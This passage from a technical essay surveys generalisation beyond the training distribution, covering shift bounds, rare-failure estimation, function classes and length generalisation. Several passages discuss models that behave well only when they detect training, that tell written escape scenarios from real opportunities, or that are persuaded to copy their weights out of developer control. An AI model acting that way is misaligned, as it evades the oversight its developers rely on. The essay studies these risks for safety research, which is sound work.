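The defender of large training sets can also claim a positive result. Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs in deployment. Suppose that on the support of $P$ the density of $Q$ is at most $W$ times that of $P$, that the relation between input and target is the same there, and that $Q$ puts a share $d$ of its inputs outside the support. Inside the support, replacing $Q$ with $P$ understates each penalty's weight by a factor of at most $W$. Outside it, no penalty can exceed $B$. Adding the two parts gives

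$$L_Q(f) \le W L_P(f) + dB$$

With $W = 50$, a training loss of 0.001, $d = 0.02$ and $B = 1$, the deployment loss is at most $0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07$. The formula uses the expected loss, so this assumes that the training loss estimates it accurately. Better training can shrink the first term towards zero, but only wider data or some further assumption can reduce the second.

The bound needs the full factor of $W$ in general, because the model's errors might all fall on inputs that make up one in a thousand training examples but 5 per cent of deployment. The bound becomes useless when inputs that were very rare in training are much more common in deployment. If one deployment prompt in a hundred comes from a region with training probability $10^{-9}$, then $W$ is at least ten million, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the training loss is below $10^{-7}$. People who search for prompts that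 make a model misbehave deliberately produce such shifts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give these searches as a reason to study behaviour that never appeared in training. A small but positive probability in the training data therefore gives little assurance about a model open to the public.

*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) uses a different bound for penalties between 0 and 1: the losses under two distributions differ by at most the total absolute difference between their densities. The two bounds are useful in different cases. If $Q$ moves one input in a thousand into a region of probability $10^{-9}$ and otherwise matches $P$, then $W$ is about a million, but the total difference is only 0.002. If $Q$ spreads its inputs over one-fiftieth of $P$, the total difference is 1.96,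 which guarantees nothing, while the bound with $W = 50$ still gives 0.05. Neither bound predicts the actual loss. The paper quotes an earlier empirical study that found a related bound of little use for predicting how well models generalise.

### Choosing what to train on

If developers can choose $P$, they can try to reduce $W$ and $d$ directly. *Learning Where to Learn* (Guerra, Nelsen and Yang, 2025) treats this choice as an optimisation problem. One of its applications is electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the conductivity inside an object from voltages and currents on its boundary. The experimenter decides which voltage patterns to apply, and networks trained on different distributions of patterns differed considerably in how well they handled new patterns.

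Their method starts from a specified family of test distributions. An inner step finds the model that best fits a candidate training distribution, and an outer step changes that distribution to lower the model's average error over the family. The paper's exact version works with kernel methods, which are mathematically simpler than neural networks. Another version needs less computation because it minimises an upper bound on the error instead. Guerra and colleagues report that both versions substantially improved out-of-distribution accuracy over training on a fixed distribution.

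The upper bound does not require the training and test supports to overlap. In its simplest form, it says that the average gap between two functions on the test distribution is at most their average gap in training plus

$$(\mathrm{Lip}(f) + \mathrm{Lip}(g))\, W_1(P, Q)$$

Here $\mathrm{Lip}$ is a function's steepest slope, and $W_1$ is the average distance one must move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the test inputs between 2 and 3, both evenly spread, so that $W_1 = 2$. In the running example, the slopes are 1 and 101, so the bound is 204, while the actual average gap is 150. If both slopes were at most 1, the bound would be 4. One of the two functions is the true relation between input and target, so using the bound requires knowing how steep that relation can be where there are no data.

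The method can reach any input within the chosen family, as long as something can supply the right answer for it. Guerra and colleagues assume an oracle that labels any input the algorithm selects. In physics, a simulator can often serve as the oracle, but most questions that people ask a chatbot have no comparable source of right answers.

When there is no list of likely test distributions, one option is to cover all possible inputs evenly. Loukas and colleagues fix a domain of inputs and consider every test distribution on it whose entropy is within $\gamma$ of the maximum, which the uniform distribution attains. For example, a distribution spread evenly over a fraction $e^{-\gamma}$ of the domain falls short of the maximum by exactly $\gamma$. They prove that if a classifier can reach the same error rate under any training distribution, then training on the uniform one gives the lowest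 worst-case error over all these test distributions. Under uneven training, a classifier can have a low error rate on the training distribution and still make mistakes over a large but sparsely sampled part of the domain, where a diverse test distribution may concentrate.

They also bound the worst case. If $r$ is the error rate under the uniform distribution, the error under any sufficiently diverse test distribution is at most

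$$\min\left\{\frac{\gamma + \log 2}{-\log r},\; r + \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2}}\right\}$$

For $r = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$, which allows a test distribution spread over 37 per cent of the domain, the bound is about 0.25. For $\gamma = 5$, which allows one spread over less than 1 per cent of the domain, it is 0.82. The guarantee weakens quickly as the test inputs become more specialised, which Loukas and colleagues describe as a curse of dimensionality. For text, the main difficulty is choosing the domain. A uniform sample of all twenty-token sequences would be almost entirely gibberish, and nobody knows how to sample evenly from the sensible ones.

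The theorem's authors acknowledge that it also leaves out inductive bias, finite-sample error and any knowledge of the test distribution. When uniform samples are unavailable, they propose giving each training example a weight inversely related to its density, capped so that a few examples don't dominate. In their experiments, this could improve on ordinary training when they could estimate the density reasonably well. Such rebalancing reduces $W$ for inputs already in the data but, like importance weighting, cannot reduce $d$.

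*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural network models of the brain, applies the idea of wider coverage to an AI system's behaviour. It compares the training data to an island and uses fork recognition to show how test inputs can lie off it. For a network trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with training data on either side. A six-tined fork is in a bay, familiar in everything but the number of tines. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is out at sea. All three may have probability zero in training, but according to the essay, the network's results on them should be very different.

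The essay proposes training on a wider range of decisions in a wider range of contexts. In one of its scenarios, a user argues persuasively that the model should help to copy its own weights out of the developer's control. In another, an argument leads towards the conclusion that the model's real goal is not the one in its instructions. If such examples make up 0.1 per cent of a run of $10^8$ examples, a kind of decision that had probability $10^{-9}$ appears 100,000 times, and getting it wrong can add up to $0.001B$ to the loss.

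The essay reports no experiments and says that little existing work tests the idea on alignment directly. It also warns that training a capable reasoner to accept a false account of its goals could backfire. In addition, a written scenario about escaping control is a different input from a real opportunity to escape. If a model can tell them apart, correct answers to the first do not determine its behaviour in the second. Wider training data cover the scenarios that someone thought to write, and perhaps cases that fall between them.

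### Measuring failures too rare to sample

The same arithmetic applies to testing as to training. Measuring a failure rate $p$ with a standard error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a standard error of one in a million takes ten million runs for a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time.

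Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that produces failures more often, then corrects for the change with the same density ratios as importance weighting. Kim and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models and took a majority vote over several answers. Failures clustered on particular values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A learned sampling distribution that favoured such values needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. On another problem, two models were both more than 99.9 per cent accurate, but their failure rates were 0.025 and 0.061 per cent. The method can search new combinations of the listed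 values, but it cannot test problems with different wording.

Randomness in a language model's output causes another kind of rare failure, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to be safe. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. To estimate the rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be far off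 for a close paraphrase.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompt to estimate how likely a model is to give an extreme response. The method uses a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, then moves in stages towards strings that produce more extreme responses. At each stage it records the share of strings that pass a higher threshold, and the product of these shares estimates the probability of the extreme response. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long output. The estimates changed substantially with the choice of second model, so Eshra and colleagues treat them as reference measures, not as rates to expect in deployment.

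OpenAI instead starts from real use. Before releasing a new model, it gives the model the contexts of realistic conversations and examines its responses, as *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a test with GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time for categories of behaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replayed conversations represent what users have already asked, so they are less informative about new uses. Eshra and colleagues also point out that the method loses resolution when a behaviour is very rare.

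Extrapolating from test results may help predict behaviour on inputs too rare to appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that scores how readily each test prompt produces a behaviour, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extends the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment. With only ten points, the forecast is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test. The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

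All these estimates depend on a reference distribution and, like held-out tests, give no information about behaviour on inputs that have probability zero under that distribution. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any input that could occur in deployment. They have in mind a model that behaves well only when it detects training. If it occasionally mistakes a test for deployment, its probability of catastrophic behaviour under the wide distribution will be small but not zero.

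Searching for such an input might be hopeless, so the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating its probability from the model's internal workings instead. In the paper's simplest example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active one time in a hundred. The probability is $10^{-40}$ if the features are independent but one in a hundred if they always occur together, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well it accounts for the relationships between features.

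Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose output tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, measured the true values with about four billion samples, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Their main internal method splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which turns $n$ observations into $n^2$ artificial ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that input searches often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Their own method, which uses internal activations, was more accurate than the earlier internal method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted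 about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

Wu and Hilton drew every input token independently in their experiments, and the behaviour they estimated was a single output token. A distribution wide enough to cover any deployment input would have to include long conversations and sequences of actions, and researchers would also need a reliable test for whether a response was catastrophic.

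## What the class of functions can settle

The models $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 100\max(0, x-1)$ both have zero loss on inputs between 0 and 1, but at $x = 2$ they return 2 and 102. If the architecture could represent only straight lines, it could not represent $g$. Two points determine a line, so $f$ would be the only model that fits the training data, and the output at $x = 2$ would have to be 2. The support-invariance argument would still be valid, but it would not apply to any two different models, because two different lines cannot agree on the whole interval.

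Every architecture restricts the functions that training can return. Fitting the data on the support of $P$ determines the function everywhere else if any two functions in the class that agree on the support also agree everywhere. In the example, straight lines meet this condition and ReLU networks do not. Assumptions of varying strength about how smooth a model is fall between these two cases.

### Continuity

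Continuity is the weakest of these assumptions. If two continuous functions $f$ and $g$ are equal almost everywhere under $P$, they agree on the whole support of $P$. Suppose they differed by some $\delta > 0$ at a point $x_0$ in the support. By continuity, they would differ by more than $\delta/2$ throughout some open region around $x_0$. That region has positive probability because $x_0$ is in the support, so $f$ and $g$ would not be equal almost everywhere.

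Requiring the model to be continuous rules out changes at isolated points within the support, such as a jump to 7 at $x = 0.5$, but only if the fit is exact. A continuous model can follow $y = x$ everywhere except in a triangular spike one billionth wide that rises to 7 at 0.5, which adds about $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ to the mean squared error.

For text, requiring continuity excludes no functions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) notes that the set of possible prompts is finite when the vocabulary is fixed and prompt length has a maximum. Every function on a finite set of separate points is continuous. A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and the rest of the network is usually continuous in those vectors. But the prompts occupy only isolated points in the space of embeddings, so continuity still allows any outputs at those points.

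### Limits on slope

A function has Lipschitz bound $K$ if $|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le K|x_1 - x_2|$ for all pairs of inputs, so its output never changes more than $K$ times as fast as its input. Suppose $f$ and $g$ have bounds $K_f$ and $K_g$ and agree on the support. For an input $x$ whose nearest point in the support is $s$, at distance $d$,

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le |f(x) - f(s)| + |g(s) - g(x)| \le (K_f + K_g)\,d$$

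If the class limits how steep its functions can be, the possible disagreement between zero-loss models grows at most in proportion to the distance from the support. In the example, if no model's slope could exceed 1 in magnitude, every zero-loss model would return a value between 0 and 2 at $x = 2$, and between 0.99 and 1.01 at $x = 1.01$.

This argument also holds when training is imperfect, because if the two models differ by up to $\varepsilon$ on the support, the limit rises only by $\varepsilon$. But like the bound Guerra and colleagues use, this limit constrains the error only if we know how steep the true relation can be.

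The limit is useful only if $K$ is small. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept a Lipschitz bound on transformers throughout training. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 reached 21 per cent accuracy on web text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of $10^{264}$, which allows practically any output at practically any distance.

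That figure is an upper limit that combines the limits for the network's components. The true constant may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is computationally hard. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal activation was 160 in the model with the enormous bound and 148,480 in the ordinary one, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. Smaller networks can have much lower bounds. An image classifier with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate as one with a bound of 7,618.8, and it kept more of its accuracy when the researchers altered the images to mislead it. So a slope limit can determine something about a network's behaviour close to the data, but nobody has yet proved a useful limit for a competitive language model.

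### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic, but a ReLU is not, because it has a corner. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (2023) states the standard result, called the identity theorem, that two analytic functions on an open connected domain agree on the whole domain if they agree on any nonempty open region of it.

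The proof for functions on the real line is short. Suppose $h = f - g$ is zero on some open interval, and consider the largest open interval containing it on which $h$ is zero. If this larger interval ended at some point, all the derivatives of $h$ would be zero at that point, because they are continuous and are zero inside the interval. The power series of $h$ around that point would then have only zero coefficients, so $h$ would be zero a little further on, which contradicts the interval ending there.

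The region of agreement doesn't have to be open. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives an elementary proof that an analytic function on a connected domain is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. So if $P$ has a probability density, two analytic models on such a domain that are equal almost everywhere under $P$ are the same function.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows that many standard transformer components are analytic, including the softmax in the attention layers, the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, and layer normalisation with its usual small constant. A transformer built from these components computes an analytic function of its instruction's embedding. If two such transformers give exactly the same outputs throughout an open region of embedding space, however small, they give the same outputs everywhere.

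In practice, the result helps very little because training never produces exact agreement. For example, adding $0.001x^{20}$ to $f(x) = x$ changes the output between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001 and raises the mean squared error there by about $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$. At $x = 2$, it changes the output by about 1,049. Both functions are polynomials, and a higher power could make the change at 2 arbitrarily large.

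Smooth networks can imitate the ReLU example too. The SiLU function is $z/(1 + e^{-z})$. If we rescale it to turn very sharply at 1, as in

$$100 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{SiLU}\big(10^6(x-1)\big)}{10^6}$$

it stays within 0.00003 of zero between 0 and 1 and equals 100 at $x = 2$. Adding it to $x$ gives an analytic model that is almost indistinguishable from $g$.

Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves a general version for functions of a complex variable. Knowing such a function on a region to any accuracy short of perfect puts no limit at all on its value at a point outside. The situation improves if the function is also known to be bounded on a larger region. Suppose we know it to eight digits on the disc of radius 1, and it stays below one half in size on the disc of radius 4. At radius 2 the data then determine about four digits. (The added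 term $0.001x^{20}$ would violate the bound, since it reaches about 1.1 billion at radius 4.)

How quickly accuracy falls with distance from the data depends strongly on the shape of the region. In a long strip of width 2, with data only at one end, the number of correct digits shrinks by a factor of about 15,000 over a distance of $2\pi$. Three correct digits at that distance would require data accurate to about 45,000 digits, whereas ordinary 32-bit arithmetic carries about seven.

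More data of the same kind would not help much. In *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) study extrapolation from slightly inaccurate values at evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. They find that extrapolation is weakly stable, but only over a limited distance that depends on how smooth the function is. Once there are enough points, adding more does not reduce the extrapolation error.

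The theorem also fails when the data do not fill a region. For any finite set of training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the polynomial $(x - x_1)\cdots(x - x_n)$ is zero at all of them, and adding any multiple of it to a model leaves the training loss unchanged. Since the set of prompts is finite, exact agreement on all the training text would not determine an analytic function anywhere else.

Even an infinite support can leave a very small class undetermined. Suppose each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal in training. A model that returns $x_1$ and a model that returns $x_2$ are both linear and agree on every training input, but on the input $(0, 1)$ the first returns 0 and the second returns 1. Linear functions of one variable passed the test at the start of this section because the support was an interval. The functions here are also linear, but the support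 is a diagonal line in a plane.

### Countable and finite classes

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, make this dependence on the data precise. They do not assume smoothness. They consider an infinite list of possible inputs, such as all whole numbers or all strings of text, each with a yes-or-no answer. The correct rule belongs to a known class. The learner receives correctly labelled inputs in stages. Each stage adds finitely many inputs, and every input eventually appears. To succeed, the learner must return a rule that is right on all inputs, including those it has not yet received.

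If the class is countable, meaning that one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner eventually succeeds whatever the correct rule is and whatever order the inputs come in. It returns the first rule on the numbered list that is consistent with the labels so far. Each wrong rule ahead of the correct one disagrees with it on some input, and that input eventually appears and eliminates the wrong rule. Countability is also necessary, because a successful learner associates every rule with some finite set of labelled inputs, and there are only countably many such sets.

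Every model that a computer can store has a finite description, so this result covers all of them. But it puts no bound on how many labels the learner needs, and the learner can succeed without the data ruling out every alternative. Suppose the possible rules are "no to every number" and, for each number $i$, "yes only to $i$". If the correct answer is always no, a learner that lists "no to every number" first is right from the start. Yet after a million labels, infinitely many other rules still fit. The learner is right because of the order of its list. That order is a preference among fitting functions, which the next section discusses.

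If the class is finite, then for any fixed order of inputs there is a number $N$ such that the first $N$ labels rule out every wrong rule, whichever rule is correct. No infinite class has such an $N$, because $N$ inputs with binary labels allow at most $2^N$ patterns of answers, so at least two rules in the class must agree on all $N$ inputs.

### Why three rules are enough for failure

Suppose the correct rule about whole numbers is one of three: "yes to all", "yes to even numbers only" or "no to all". The labels of 1 and 2 identify it, but the labels of a million even numbers may not, because the first two rules both answer yes to every even number.

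Yang, Li and colleagues prove that something like this can happen in every class with at least three rules. Take any three rules in the class. There are only two possible answers, so at least two of the rules must agree at each input. Since there are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, at least one pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the training set consists of any number $M$ of those inputs, the learner receives the same labels whichever rule of that pair is correct, so it is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

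Hence, even if a developer chooses a class with only three functions, the minimum for this result, no amount of training data is enough for every split into training and test inputs. Wolpert's theorem, by contrast, averages over all possible targets.

The proof depends on outputs coming from a fixed list of answers. With $k$ possible answers, it works for any class of more than $k$ functions, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes little difference. The proof can fail for numerical outputs. For example, the values of a straight line in one dimension at any two different inputs determine the line, whatever split one chooses, because two different lines cross at most once.

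A developer might also object that nobody would train on even numbers alone, and the theorem is a worst case that does not imply that most splits fail. But gaps can arise without an adversary, as when two features happen to agree throughout the training data. Anyone can check whether the training inputs distinguish three rules, but a neural network's class of functions is too large for anyone to list every pair and check it.

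If the learner keeps receiving correct answers after deployment, the ambiguity may lead to few wrong predictions. A classical result by Littlestone implies that, for a finite class of $m$ rules, some learner makes at most $\log_2 m$ wrong predictions, whatever order the inputs arrive in. For the three rules above, that is at most one wrong prediction. However, it may come after a million correct ones, and the result does not limit how harmful it is.

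### Full and partial support

The same paper also considers random training data. Suppose the training distribution $P$ gives every input positive probability and the class contains $m$ rules. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest probability, over all pairs of rules, that a training input distinguishes the two. The probability that $n$ independent examples fail to distinguish some pair is at most

$$m(m-1)(1-\alpha)^n$$

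This goes to zero as $n$ grows, so a large enough sample identifies the correct rule with high probability, and the learner then does well under any deployment distribution. For the three rules, suppose one training input in a thousand is odd, so $\alpha = 0.001$. With 10,000 examples, the probability of failure is below 0.03 per cent. If only one input in a billion is odd, reducing that probability to 1 per cent takes about 6.4 billion examples by the formula.

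The theorem therefore gives the most confidence when rules disagree on common inputs. The networks that fit on a given computer also form a finite class, but some pairs of them differ only on one extremely unlikely prompt, so $\alpha$ is too small to be useful.

Without full support, the guarantee can fail even if $P$ covers infinitely many inputs. Yang, Li and colleagues construct a training distribution with infinite support that leaves two rules indistinguishable, for every class of three or more rules and every deployment distribution $Q$ that gives all inputs positive probability. In the example, suppose $P$ spreads its probability over all even numbers and half the inputs in deployment are odd. Any answer a learner gives for an odd number is wrong under either "yes to all" or "yes to even numbers only", so its error rates under the two rules add up to at least one half. Its error rate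 is therefore at least 25 per cent under one of them, however large the training set.

A distribution can identify the correct rule without full support, as long as its support includes inputs on which the candidate rules differ. One that produced only the numbers 1 and 2, for example, would be enough for the three rules here.

### Training on short strings, testing on long ones

Researchers have worked out this kind of guarantee in most detail for length generalisation, where a model trains on short inputs and must handle longer ones. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training strings must be if the correct rule has a complexity of at most $c$. The answer is the smallest length $N$ such that any two different rules within that limit disagree on some string no longer than $N$. If the training strings are all shorter than $N$, two rules can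 fit the same data, so no learner can always choose correctly. A learner that returns the simplest rule consistent with the data always succeeds once the training strings reach length $N$.

Finite automata are the clearest case. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. If the correct automaton has $q$ states, its answers on all strings up to length $2q - 2$ determine its answers on all longer strings.

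The figure is the sum of three lengths. A string of at most $q - 1$ symbols can reach any state, and one more symbol follows any transition from that state. The learner identifies the resulting state by which continuations the automaton accepts from it. The empty continuation separates the states into two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each time the continuations are allowed to be one symbol longer, at least one more group splits off, until all $q$ states are separated, so continuations of at most $q - 2$ symbols are enough. The total is $(q-1) + 1 + (q-2) = 2q - 2$.

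For an automaton with ten states and two symbols, a complete training set consists of all 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols. These strings determine the answer even for a string of a million symbols, which is far outside the training support. This is a strong example of a function class determining behaviour outside the support, but it relies on the training set being complete. With 100 states, a complete set would contain about $8 \times 10^{59}$ strings.

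Context-free grammars describe nested structures such as brackets and the syntax of programming languages. A sufficient length exists for each size of grammar, but no algorithm can compute it from the size. If an algorithm could, we could also decide whether any two grammars describe the same language, by computing the length and comparing the grammars on every string up to that length. Logicians have shown that no algorithm can decide this. Yang, Li and colleagues extend the result from ordering inputs by length to any other order that a computer can generate.

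Both cases occur among transformers. Theorists often study transformers through C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. A C-RASP program can check, for example, that a string contains as many a's as b's. Chen and colleagues obtained bounds for simple programs with one or two layers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) then showed that no computable bound exists for the class of all two-layer programs.

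| Class of rules | Measure of complexity | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | $q$ states | $2q - 2$ |
| One-layer C-RASP | constants up to $T$ | proportional to $T^2$ |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | constants up to $T$, $K$ heads | $T$ to a power proportional to $K$ |
| Transformers with fixed precision throughout | size of the network | exponential in size |
| Two-layer C-RASP in general | size of the program | no computable bound |
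| Context-free grammars | size of the grammar | no computable bound |

The proof for general two-layer programs uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For any such equation, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. The program rejects every string if the equation has no solution, and every string of ordinary length if the smallest solution is enormous, so only an enormously long training string could distinguish the two cases. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution, so none can compute how long the training strings must be.

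The result covers transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside the attention layers. Real hardware rounds there too, so the exponential bound is more relevant, but it is hardly more encouraging. A one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can compute the rule "accept if there are at least $2^p$ a's". For $p = 16$, this rule rejects every string shorter than 65,536 symbols, so on training strings below that length it is identical to the rule that rejects everything.

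These are limits on what the data alone can settle in the worst case, and a trained network can do better if training happens to favour the right rule. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on languages that automata can recognise. They reliably handled strings much longer than those in training when a C-RASP program could express the language, but their accuracy collapsed soon after the training length when none could. Theory partly explains this, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the guarantees for C-RASP assume an idealised form of learning and concern what happens in the limit, as training covers longer and longer inputs.

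Transformers in such controlled experiments also succeed only partially. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite some that generalised from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, before their accuracy declined. In a 2021 experiment they describe, models with up to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit addition, although training on 30 digits let them generalise to 60. All the transformers in the formal-language experiments were large enough to represent the correct rule, so its presence in the class of functions did not guarantee that training would find it.

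### The same class under another split

The bound of $2q - 2$ holds only when the training set contains all strings up to that length. An automaton that accepts every string of a's and b's needs one state, and one that accepts only strings without a b needs two. The formula gives a length of 2, and the string "b" distinguishes them. But if the training set contains only strings of a's, the two automata agree on all of it, even if some strings are a million symbols long.

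Yang, Li and colleagues prove that for any infinite countable class with only finitely many rules at each level of complexity, and any growth rate chosen in advance, some order of inputs makes the required stage grow faster than that rate. A guarantee about length for some class of transformers therefore doesn't carry over to theorem difficulty, recursion depth or plan length, which each order the same inputs differently and need their own proofs.

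A guarantee of this kind therefore depends on both the class of functions and the split. This dependence can also help a developer. For any numbered list of rules, Yang, Li and colleagues construct an order of inputs that makes the first $m$ rules distinguishable from one another by stage $m$. At each stage they add inputs on which the next rule differs from each of the earlier ones, so whoever chooses the training data has to know where the candidate rules disagree.

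## What the training procedure settles

A training run returns only one function, even when the loss alone does not determine which one. The initial weights, the data and their order, the settings and the random seeds together determine the result, apart from small hardware effects. The open questions are which function the whole procedure selects and whether anyone can predict it.

The seeds belong on that list even when the starting weights are identical. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small language model 60 times on answers it scored itself. Every run began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but some produced models that claimed to have feelings and another produced hyphenated word salad. This was a toy project with an unusually loose reward, and most procedures leave less to chance.

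### Two linear examples

Suppose the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained with squared loss on examples in which $x_2$ is always zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is the average of $2(f(x) - y)\,x_2$, which is zero, so gradient descent never changes $w_2$. If random initialisation set $w_2$ to 0.3, the trained model adds 3 to its output for an input with $x_2 = 10$.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\rho$, the unused weight after $t$ steps is

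$$w_2(t) = (1 - \eta\rho)^t\, w_2(0)$$

If $\eta\rho = 10^{-4}$, the weight falls from 0.3 to 0.11 after 10,000 steps and to about 0.00001 after 100,000. The second feature then has practically no effect on the trained model's output, whatever the seed. That may be sensible if the feature is noise, but disastrous if it records whether a fire alarm is ringing and the alarm never rang during training.

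In the earlier case, the two features are always equal in training. If $y = x_1$, every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ has zero loss. The pair with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. At the new input $(1, -1)$, this pair predicts 0, whereas the rule $y = x_1$ gives 1.

Gradient descent finds this solution if both weights start at zero. The features are equal in the training data, so both weights receive the same gradient and rise together until they add up to 1. If they start at $a$ and $b$ instead, their difference stays at $a - b$. That difference is the model's output at $(1, -1)$, so training never changes that output. A thousand runs from zero would all give 0 there, so their agreement is no evidence that 0 is right.

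Which fit has the smallest norm also depends on the units. Suppose we record the second feature in units a tenth of the size, so that $x_2 = 10x_1$ in training. The smallest-norm fit is now $w_1 = 1/101$ and $w_2 = 10/101$. The same input we used to write as $(1, -1)$ is now $(1, -10)$, and the prediction for it changes from 0 to about −0.98. As with "green" and "grue", which continuation counts as simplest depends on the vocabulary used to describe the data.

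### The kernel formula

Neural networks are not linear in their inputs, but a very wide one is almost linear in the small changes that training makes to its parameters. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, used this to write down the result of training without running it. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the initial parameters $\theta_0$:

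$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $f_0$ is the function that the network computes before training. The similarity between two inputs, called the neural tangent kernel, is

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_0(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_0(x')$$

It measures how far a training step that raises the output at $x'$ also raises the output at $x$. For squared loss and very small steps, training to convergence gives

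$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + k(x, X)\, K^{-1}\, \big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs, $y$ for their targets, and $K$ for the table of similarities between training inputs.

With a single training example $(x_1, y_1)$, the formula reduces to

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{k(x, x_1)}{k(x_1, x_1)}\,\big(y_1 - f_0(x_1)\big)$$

The network starts with an error of $y_1 - f_0(x_1)$ on the training example, and training removes it. An input half as similar to $x_1$ as $x_1$ is to itself gets half the correction, and an input with zero similarity keeps its initial output. With many examples, the factor $K^{-1}$ prevents the procedure from counting the same correction several times when training inputs are similar to one another.

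Both linear examples are special cases, because the kernel of a linear model is the ordinary dot product. The dot product of $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ is zero, so training on inputs with equal features cannot move the output at $(1, -1)$. The dot product of $(0, 1)$ with any input whose second feature is zero is also zero.

The formula applies to every input, inside or outside the support, so it fully specifies what this procedure selects. It also separates the predictable part from the random part. As width goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on the seed, and only $f_0$ varies between runs. The correction removes most of this variation at inputs that resemble the training data, but none of it at inputs with no similarity to the data, where more data of the same kind would not reduce it either.

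The result is exact only for infinitely wide networks, though Lee and colleagues found close agreement in networks of practical size, including one used for images. They also noted the objection that this regime may be too simple to describe realistic networks. Because the kernel never changes, the network cannot learn during training to treat two inputs as alike. The kernel formula is now best understood as a special case that we can solve completely, and more recent work concentrates on what it leaves out. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes large models as starting unorganised and acquiring internal structure as they train, and argues that this structure determines how they generalise.

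### Why a weight penalty escapes the argument

Instead of shrinking the weights at each step, a developer can add their squares to the training criterion:

$$J(\theta) = L_P(f_\theta) + \rho\,\|\theta\|^2$$

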